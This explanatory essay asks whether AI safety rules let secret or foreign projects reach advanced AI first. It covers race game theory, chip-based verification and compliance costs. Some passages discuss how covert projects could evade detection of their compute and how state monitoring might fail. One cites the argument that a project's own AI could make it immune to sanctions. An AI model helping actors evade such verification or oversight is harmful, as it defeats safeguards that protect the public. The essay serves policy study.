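# Does safety regulation of AI let non-cooperating projects reach advanced AI first?

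## The claim, the reply and what each assumes

Safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, treaties and public commitments under which developers report on powerful AI systems, test them, limit their scale or stop building them. A long-standing objection is that such rules delay only the developers who obey them, by months, and so let a secretive or foreign project that ignores them reach advanced AI first.

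Defenders of regulation reply that a project outside the rules still needs many specialised chips, scarce researchers, and outside connections such as suppliers, published research and access to other developers' models. Hiding these slows the project, and every purchase, hire and power line gives someone a chance to notice it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, makes a recent version of this objection. NIPP (2026) argues that China knows it is behind, especially in general-purpose models and the hardware to run them, and so gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. This gives China a reason to favour rules that bind others. Such rules might not be enough for China to finish first, because the further behind a rival is, the longer the delay it needs.

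Both sides mostly assume that it would be more dangerous for a non-cooperating project (one that does not follow the rule) to finish first than for a cooperating one. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) gives a reason to worry about non-cooperating projects even when they finish later. If every project carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the period of risk, and many projects may be unable or unwilling to put resources into safety. For example, if each project carried an independent 5 per cent risk (an invented figure), the chance of surviving twenty projects would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent.

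### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The frontier moves, so a project that secretly reproduces a two-year-old model is still behind the leading developers. A developer's lead is how many months earlier it reaches a given capability than another developer does. Because the lead is a length of time, one can subtract the delay a rule causes from it. A developer that is nine months ahead and loses three months to a rule is still six months ahead, provided its rival's pace doesn't change.

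A rule's compliance cost includes the delay it causes for those who follow it, the money and staff time they spend, and the capability they give up.

Compute means both the computing work that goes into training or running a model and the chips that do that work. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations per second each chip can perform, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. A project with a tenth of the chips can therefore complete the same run, but it needs roughly ten times as long.

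Followers usually build on what a leader has already worked out. Fast-following means copying, buying or learning that work to progress at lower cost. One way is distillation, in which the follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is to use open weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and build on it without repeating the training. Distillation and open weights support both sides of the dispute. They shrink the lead by keeping followers close behind, but a follower that relies on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down.

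Verification means one party checking that another is keeping to agreed rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, grouped by target: covert projects (which conceal their existence or true purpose), organisations that have declared high-risk work, the use of declared chips, and non-proliferation more broadly. Some forms of verification, such as inspections, need the other side's consent, but satellite imagery and intercepted communications, which arms-control specialists call national technical means, do not.

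### Kinds of rule and kinds of non-cooperator

Rules differ greatly in how much they slow the developers who obey them. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority about its large training runs, test results or accidents, which is mostly paperwork. A duty to test before release keeps a finished model from customers for a while, but the developer can keep training the next one. Limits on compute or research restrict development itself. A full halt stops all work above some level until the parties agree to resume.

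Actual proposals can combine these. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, propose a halt that works through limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation (measured in FLOP) used in training and restrict research into better algorithms, while the public kept access to current, safe applications.

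The projects that stay outside a rule differ just as much. A domestic rival may break the law or fall outside it, for instance by staying below a size threshold. A company in a country without the rule can work openly because it breaks no law. A covert state project has public funding and the protection of an intelligence service. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, sketched early versions of all three when he asked whether governments would take over private AI research. Private developers might stay underground long enough to avoid a takeover, though he thought this less likely as surveillance improved. They might also move to a "safe haven" country, unless other states prevented it, as they try to suppress terrorism abroad. However, he thought it reasonably likely that governments would control AI development or work closely with a company such as Google.

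The strength of the objection depends on both the rule and the non-cooperator. The judgements in the table below are based on the logic of each case, before any costs or leads are measured.

| Rule | Domestic rival that evades the law or falls outside it | Company in a country without the rule | Covert state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Weak: it saves some paperwork and may risk prosecution | Weak: the developers who comply lose little time | Weak: little to gain, and secrecy has its own costs |
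| Tests before release | Weak to moderate: earlier sales, which also make it visible | Moderate: earlier sales, and revenue to buy compute | Weak: it has no product to sell, and the leader's internal work continues |
| Limits on compute or research | Moderate: real time to gain, but its chips and staff are within reach of the authorities | Strong: it can build in the open | Moderate to strong: the state shields it, but hiding slows it |
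| Full halt | Moderate: more time to catch up, and more time for investigators | Strongest: any lead runs out eventually | Strong if nobody finds it |

A rule that delays the leading project by three months can let a rival finish first only if the rival is less than three months behind. A halt differs in kind from the other rules because the delay grows for as long as the halt lasts. Even a rival that is years behind and working slowly will eventually pass a leader that has stopped. The size of the lead determines only how long this takes, so the defence of a halt depends on finding the rival and stopping it.

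The company abroad is the hard case for the standing reply, since a project that operates openly has none of the disadvantages of hiding. It may still depend on imported chips or on a leader's published work. If a treaty brings its country under the rule, the company must comply, break its own country's law, or continue in secret with its government's help. Wider agreement therefore brings more projects under the rule but makes it necessary to detect those that continue in secret. The example of an open foreign competitor works as an argument against a halt, but it gives little support to opponents of reporting duties, which only require developers to fill in a few forms.

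### The first texts

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) records that several authors had called for regulation to slow the development of AI. Some of those who expected an "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design their successors, had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt. They sometimes cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the paper examines how the AI case differs from the nuclear one. The philosopher David Chalmers heard the same objection at the West Point military academy, as he reported in a 2010 article that Tomasik quotes. Cadets and staff there agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

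Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave several reasons why AI might be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research can go ahead with "only skilled researchers and computing hardware". To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout the territory of every participating state. States can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a violator who secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be powerful enough to withstand sanctions. Small leads could also matter enormously, since a rival a few months behind might be many technological generations behind once AI was speeding up its own development. But Shulman and Armstrong also thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident in development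 would threaten everyone, and they suggested that early AI systems might make enforcement easier.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis argued against Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had urged humanity to give up the technologies that lead to human-level AI. McGinnis argued that if the United States did so, rogue nations would have a greater incentive to develop them. He thought a global agreement would fail because compliance would be too hard to verify. There are many routes to AI, and people can do the research "in a garage" or in institutions no richer than colleges, whereas there are few ways to build a nuclear bomb and all of them need substantial infrastructure. He also thought a state would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, given how profitable the inventions could be, so his argument covers domestic rivals as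 well as foreign ones.

McGinnis's alternative was public funding for "friendly" AI, which could help guard against dangerous AI from elsewhere if it kept a head start in computing power. That fits poorly with the idea that a project in a garage could reach advanced AI first. If computing power gives a lasting advantage, a project with little of it is at a disadvantage, which is a large part of the reply to his objection.

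James Miller's *Singularity Rising* (2012) describes both possibilities in speeches by an American president to his generals. Miller posted these passages in the online discussion of Tomasik's essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In one speech, the president has little hope of penetrating the Chinese programme because it consists of twenty software engineers. He rejects mutual monitoring because each side would show the other a fake programme while continuing the real one in secret, and he orders his own team to proceed quickly. In another, the Chinese effort is large enough for American spies to locate, and the president orders an immediate bombing. His response depends on whether the project is small enough to hide.

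In their 2013 survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reported the view that AI is easier to hide than nuclear weapons. They answered that cutting-edge research needs large investments, which others might detect.

### What has changed since 2013

At that time the answer was a guess, because nobody knew that frontier AI would need hundreds of megawatts of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, draw about 130 megawatts. Scher and colleagues therefore regard verification as practical, since AI chips are also expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Shulman and Armstrong named the right inputs in 2011, but the word "only" is out of date, because frontier development no longer happens in a garage or a room with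 twenty engineers.

Size makes a project easier to find, which supports the reply but doesn't settle it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, concludes that hiding a site of even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that one cannot rule it out with full confidence. States may also be poor observers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* examines a proposal under which rival states would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. It argues that the United States and China are both prone to fail at the observation this would require.

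The need for chips may not last, either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* suggests that the compute-heavy approach may stop yielding rapid breakthroughs, which would make control over high-end chips much less effective. The essay adds that people can copy technical knowledge without limit, and that companies have commercial reasons to spread their trained models widely. The reply depends on how developers build AI now. A method that needed few enough chips would undermine much of it, and the older view could become right again.

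### Five conditions

The objection succeeds against a particular rule only if five things are all true. They are not independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities would be misleading. Someone who expects a catastrophe if the wrong project wins may oppose a rule even if the chance that all five are true is modest. But if any one is false, the rule does not cause the non-cooperating project to reach advanced AI first.

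1. The rule costs real time. Fees and staff hours matter only so far as they postpone new capabilities, and a delay to a product's release need not delay the research behind it.

2. The rival escapes that cost. An open project abroad may escape it entirely. A covert project avoids the compliance cost but takes on the costs of concealment, which could be larger.

3. The lead is smaller than the delay. The delay that counts is the net one, after subtracting whatever time the rival loses by hiding or by going without supplies.

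4. The rival can advance without the leader. The Soviet bomb test of 1949, as Shulman and Armstrong note, owed much to espionage inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. A follower who depends on the leader's work in this way slows down when the leader does.

5. Nobody finds and stops the rival in time. Discovery alone is not enough. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, includes in its analysis of AI verification the question "whether detection would come soon enough to be useful", and has the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. On Shulman and Armstrong's argument the deadline is the point at which the project's own AI makes its owner strong enough to ignore the consequences.

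## When a delay on one side changes who finishes first

A short formula expresses the condition that a rule's net delay must exceed the lead. Let L be the lead in months and D the delay that the rule causes the leader. Let F be the time the follower loses because a slower leader gives it less to copy, and H the time it loses by hiding. If the leader would have finished in month T without the rule, it now finishes in month T + D, and the follower finishes in month T + L + F + H. The follower therefore finishes first only if:

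D > L + F + H

If the leader is seven months ahead, the rule delays it by six, and the follower loses no time (L = 7, D = 6, F = H = 0), the leader still finishes first by one month. If the rule instead delays the leader by twelve months and the follower loses three because it has less to copy (L = 7, D = 12, F = 3, H = 0), the follower finishes first by two months, since twelve is more than seven plus three. If working in secret delayed the follower by another three months, the leader would finish first by one month. These numbers are invented, and much of the dispute over regulation is about the real values.

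F usually grows with D, because a longer delay to the leader leaves the follower longer without anything new to copy. A project that only copies can draw level with the leader but can't overtake it. In the second case, the follower loses a quarter of a month for every month the leader loses, so the rule must delay the leader by more than nine and a third months, rather than seven, before the follower can pass. A follower that lost a full month for every month of the leader's delay would never pass.

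### When progress feeds on itself

The formula gives a month the same value at every stage. This is wrong if AI speeds up its own development, which is why Shulman and Armstrong thought small leads could matter so much. For example, the path to advanced AI might have four stages that take eight, four, two and one months because each stage speeds up the next. If the rival is seven months behind, it is one month into the first stage when the leader completes that stage. When the leader completes the last stage, fifteen months after starting, the rival has only just completed the first. The lead is still seven months, but it has grown from less than one stage to three.

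The delay also depends on what the rule restricts. A six-month pause leaves the leader one month ahead at the finish, whenever it happens. But a rule that stopped the leader from using AI in its research would keep every stage at eight months. The leader would then need 32 months instead of 15, and a rival outside the rule would finish ten months before the leader.

The timing of a pause matters too, even if it doesn't change who finishes first. If the leader pauses for six months after the third stage, the rival moves from the first stage to the middle of the third. The rival would gain much less capability during an early pause. This matters if the leader could use its advantage before the finish, for example to stop the rival or protect itself from it.

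### Trading safety for speed

The formula also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival may respond to a rule by slowing down, speeding up or taking more risks. Game theorists have modelled these responses.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The winner's safety level is its probability of success, and failure is a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

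Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of µ divided by e times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore means less safety. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

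| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But with two teams, µ at 1 and e at 0.5, knowledge lowers the chance of disaster, from 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent if both know everything. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

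When teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Competition still makes that team less careful, so a race can be harmful even if it doesn't change who finishes first.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a rule that binds only one team, but their payoffs show what it would do. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, e is 1, and the stronger team leads by 0.2. Without a rule, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the weaker team would gain by undercutting anything higher, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If a law forces the stronger team to be fully safe, the weaker team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent.

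If the lead is 0.6, the same law instead raises the chance of disaster from 40 to about 60 per cent. The stronger team is worse off under the law in both cases, because it sees no value in its rival's success. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding a disaster would support the law in the first case and oppose it in the second.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would make the racers better off as a whole. They simulated a population of 100 players who race in pairs. A safe player pays a cost in every round. An unsafe player avoids the cost and moves s times as fast, but has a probability p of losing all its gains. The players share some income in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An unsafe player that is caught earns nothing in that round.

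In this evolutionary model, some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever is earning more, so successful strategies spread through the population without anyone having to calculate the best one.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe players each get half the prize on average. Two unsafe players also get half each, and reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or:

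p > 1 − 1/s

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this before it spreads, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an equal mix of opponents, an unsafe player wins three times as much of the prize as a safe one, before adjusting for speed and risk. The second threshold is therefore:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and leaves the players better off, so a safety rule would take away some of their gains. Above 78 per cent, players choose safety anyway. Regulation helps between the two, where everyone would gain from safety but unsafe development still spreads. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it in this middle range but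 suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low.

The chance of getting caught appears in neither threshold because losing a round's income hardly matters compared with the prize. Han and colleagues found the same result for short races when a caught player could also lose its income in every later round. Such fines wouldn't deter a project that expected to finish soon. The authorities would have to slow the project down or keep it from getting the prize. Han and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of development appears essential in short races.

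With more competitors, it becomes more likely that an unsafe one wins. Regulation would then help under a wider range of conditions, and the range in which players choose safety on their own disappears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about states. National law can sometimes control a "race to the bottom", but this is hard across borders, and the least cautious participant may determine the outcome for everyone.

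In a long race, income matters more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads without intervention. Where the risk is low, players may be so cautious that less monitoring would leave them better off. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. This is a problem for regulators because an unsafe rival also gains most from its speed in those races.

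The thresholds come from the average payoff to the players, so they leave out harm to people who aren't in the race. Counting that harm would lower the level of risk at which safety is preferable. The model also leaves out head starts, but one can be added to the inequality. If a safe developer needs twelve months and an unsafe one needs eight, the safe developer wins only if it starts more than four months earlier.

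### A rule that binds one country

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a Baseline strategy or an Accelerated one, which is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk.

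The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the more cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Both countries also lose c if either accelerates, because a hastily built AGI endangers both.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from this and loses c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so in this model it always does better to accelerate too. If the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual caution. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what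 the other does.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The table gives the expected payoffs for two values of c, with country 1's payoff first.

| Country 1's choice | Country 2's choice | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
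| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

The case where c is 1 shows the objection to regulation in its simplest form. Without a law, both countries accelerate and get 5 each. If a law binds country 1 to Baseline, country 2 gets 6 from Baseline or 7 from accelerating, so it still accelerates. Country 1's payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the shared danger is unchanged.

If c is 3 instead, both countries may again accelerate, each because it expects the other to, and get 3 each. If the same law then binds country 1 to Baseline, country 2 gets 6 from Baseline and 5 from accelerating, so it slows down too and both countries get 6. The one-sided rule doubles both payoffs because country 2 no longer fears that country 1 will race ahead.

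The rule can also succeed when c is only 1, if acceleration makes less difference to who finishes first. With x at 0.45, country 2 gets a payoff of 5.4 from accelerating alone, less than the 6 it gets from Baseline. Dependence on the leader's work and the cost of hiding could both have this effect, so besides keeping the rival behind, they also give it less reason to race. But Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as equals, so we can't tell from their model how large a lead would be enough.

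They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until then. With c at 1 and x back at 0.25, accelerating alone has a net benefit of 1 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 50 per cent, mutual caution holds only if it raises ordinary returns by more than 1 per round. If the chance is 10 per cent, an extra 0.11 is enough. Cooperation is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems far away, provided that caution brings higher returns in the meantime. If faster development also brought better products, patience would make cooperation harder.

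Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. This threat only works if the countries can detect a breach, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but note that it might in reality rise as research accumulates. Cooperation would then become harder to maintain as AGI came closer.

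### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the lead in its model. The paper responds to critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. One critic, the American Enterprise Institute, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

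In one model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing is safe but slow. The result depends on the size of the lead, the advantage from winning, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the harm from a catastrophe, which can be greater than the value of winning.

If the potential harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small and the two are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the states can face a trust problem like the coordination game in the RAND model. They can also reach an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard sees a small chance of winning and doesn't fear catastrophe enough to give it up. The frontrunner pauses anyway, partly because its lead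 makes it likely to win. A large lead can therefore make pausing worthwhile even when the rival keeps racing.

This preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure is only an estimate based on surveys of experts. But the model allows for the objection to regulation as one of four possible outcomes.

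*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race with no finish line. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

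If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms limit their own speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Either can happen at intermediate levels of risk. Under pacing, a firm that is behind still develops as fast as it can. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are tied, both hold back unless they are already too far beyond the safety level. The follower catches up, as the objection predicts, but then has the same reason to stop as the leader had.

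Pacing becomes harder if a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes races more dangerous, but their result comes from a model in which teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when they see a rival speeding up, so they gain less by cheating. Real developers can also change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to whether states and companies should monitor each other.

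### Whether the first to finish wins

Most of these models reward whoever finishes first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that there may be no race worth winning.

Grace begins with an ordinary arms race, in which a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changes the game so that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and everyone loses ten units. Nobody has a reason to build in that game, even if the other player is building, because building would only add to their losses.

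In a third game, building leads to destruction half the time and to the ordinary arms race otherwise. A player who builds alone expects to lose one unit, while a player who refrains when the other builds expects to lose ten. If both build, each expects to lose six. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. With Grace's payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and nobody should build if it is above 90 per cent. She made up the payoffs, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that a player can't tell whether to race without an estimate of the danger.

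She also found, in more detailed models, that slowing down can be the best choice even when the danger is fairly low and the opponent is racing. In one of them, AI that doesn't share its makers' aims has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking the world into something mediocre. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also benefits the opponent. This is still the player's best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Followers may likewise copy safety methods along with everything else, which would be a benefit of copying that the inequality leaves out.

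Grace has heard friends reply that even if a race will probably end in death, there is some chance of survival, and the winner's values might then shape the whole future. On this view, it could be worth racing to keep a rival with worse values from winning. Grace doubts that foreign values would turn out much worse than local ones but accepts that the question is complicated. Armstrong and colleagues' enmity parameter measures the same disagreement, since racing is more attractive to someone who thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

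Players who believe they are in a race behave as if they were. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of the evolutionary model, cites the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology, to argue that belief in an AI race can make the race real in its consequences. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

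However, games of this kind often give players good reason to race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which a safe company earns 1.0 per round against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe one, and also advances one and a half times as fast. The only drawback of being unsafe is a risk that builds up during the game. People's choices in such games show how they respond to competition when speed is rewarded, but not whether governments would race towards something they expected to kill them.

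Grace partly accepts this answer. She says that holding back doesn't necessarily make sense if the opponent is racing by mistake, although she recommends combining restraint with communication. In the payoff table, suppose c is really 3, but country 2 believes it is 1. If a law binds country 1 to Baseline, country 2 accelerates because it expects to get 7 instead of 6, but it gets only 5. Country 1 gets 1, which is less than the 3 it would have got by racing. If country 1 could convince country 2 of the true value of c, both would get 6 under the same law.

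## What safety rules and pauses cost the developers that accept them

In the inequality D > L + F + H, D is the delay that a rule causes the leader. Complying with the rule adds to D directly only through lost capability work. Money and staff time spent on compliance add to D if the developer would otherwise have spent them on research or chips, and a late release adds to D if the developer needed the revenue to build its next model.

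### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety and security duties on companies whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and are available in the EU. The European AI Office, which enforces these duties, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply by evaluating their models, reducing the risks they find, setting up internal governance, and tracking and reporting incidents. Signatories had to comply from August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later. Meta declined to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

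California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, this includes any later training that modifies the model, and developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have additional duties. The law mainly requires developers to write a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (or 24 hours in the most urgent cases), and have a policy for employees who raise concerns, according to the National Law Review.

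The penalties are modest. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* gives a maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53, and only large developers can be liable. A company that cared only about money might risk that fine to save a few weeks. The EU's fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version, which covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. That version also covered smaller models distilled from large ones, which could otherwise have stayed below the compute threshold. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits.

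These four laws mostly require large companies to write documentation, run tests and report problems to the authorities. None of them caps a developer's compute or halts its research, so complying should mostly take money and staff time.

### What compliance costs

There appears to be no careful published estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the EU's frontier duties cost the companies they cover. Most of the figures people quote are for other kinds of rules or much smaller AI systems.

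*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the total expense of an AI system. The estimate comes from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, published three years before the EU adopted the Act and before legislators had added duties for general-purpose models, so it can't have measured the cost of those duties. The 2026 paper also argues that developers should automate compliance, and a high estimate of the cost of manual compliance supports that argument.

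*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines how companies might get around the Act, gives the same 17 per cent figure alongside estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems. The two figures agree only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop. For a €1 billion model, 17 per cent would be €170 million, while €400,000 would be 0.04 per cent. Much of the compliance work is the same for cheap and expensive models, so a percentage taken from small systems is a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier models.

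Critics of regulation have reason to distrust official figures too. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok played compliance officers at companies subject to a California privacy law and a federal rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The models' estimates of the hours required consistently led to much higher costs than the official ones. But the models had no payroll records to consult, so this is weak evidence for any particular number.

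In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, written for AEI, Rinehart (2025) used the same technique to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Even if that is right, it is a poor guide to the cost of regulating frontier AI, because AB 1018 would regulate ordinary businesses that use software to make consequential decisions. Its total cost could be large because so many firms would have to comply. A frontier law covers a handful of companies, for which $6 million over ten years is trivial.

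An appendix to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training cost $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of individual training programmes for frontier models in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

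### Alexander's one per cent

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety testing would add a thousandth or less to the cost of training GPT-6. He considers SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which all require roughly the same disclosures and tests. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. He guesses that their annual budgets are $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company that has to pay higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train.

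People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested that the total would be 1 per cent of training costs. He thinks the next round of laws, with outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1 per cent.

He also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold step is worth the same amount of time, a developer that gets 2 per cent less compute for its money is delayed by log₁₀(1.02), or about 0.0086, of one to two years, which is three to six days. These laws would therefore let a rival finish first only if it were less than a week behind.

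Alexander's calculation depends on a doubtful price for GPT-6. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives estimates that put the cost of a frontier model at a small fraction of what Alexander expected. If those estimates are closer to the truth, testing at $25 million would be 2.5 per cent of a $1 billion training run. If the larger allowance for complexity and delay is also a fixed sum, it would be $250 million, or 25 per cent of the run. By the same conversion, that is equivalent to a delay of five to ten weeks.

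The 25 per cent estimate is probably too pessimistic. Alexander's informants may have meant 1 per cent of the training cost, which would be only $10 million here. A year's testing should also be compared with a year's total spending on development, of which *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the final training run "only the visible tip". Fixed costs also become a smaller share of the total as models become more expensive. The same paper reports that the cost of the final run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed cost equal to 25 per cent of the run would equal about 7 per cent a year later.

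Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Alexander's estimate. AEI's complaint about official figures also applies to his, because he based it on guesses and private conversations. A stronger objection is that he estimated the cost of the laws as written, and a developer that takes safety seriously may have to do much more than they require. He allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens could add up, which he thinks might tip a close race. The events of 2026 give some idea of what stronger precautions cost.

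### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 for safety reasons, though no law required them to. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Companies use RL to make models better at long tasks such as programming, often giving them access to software tools.

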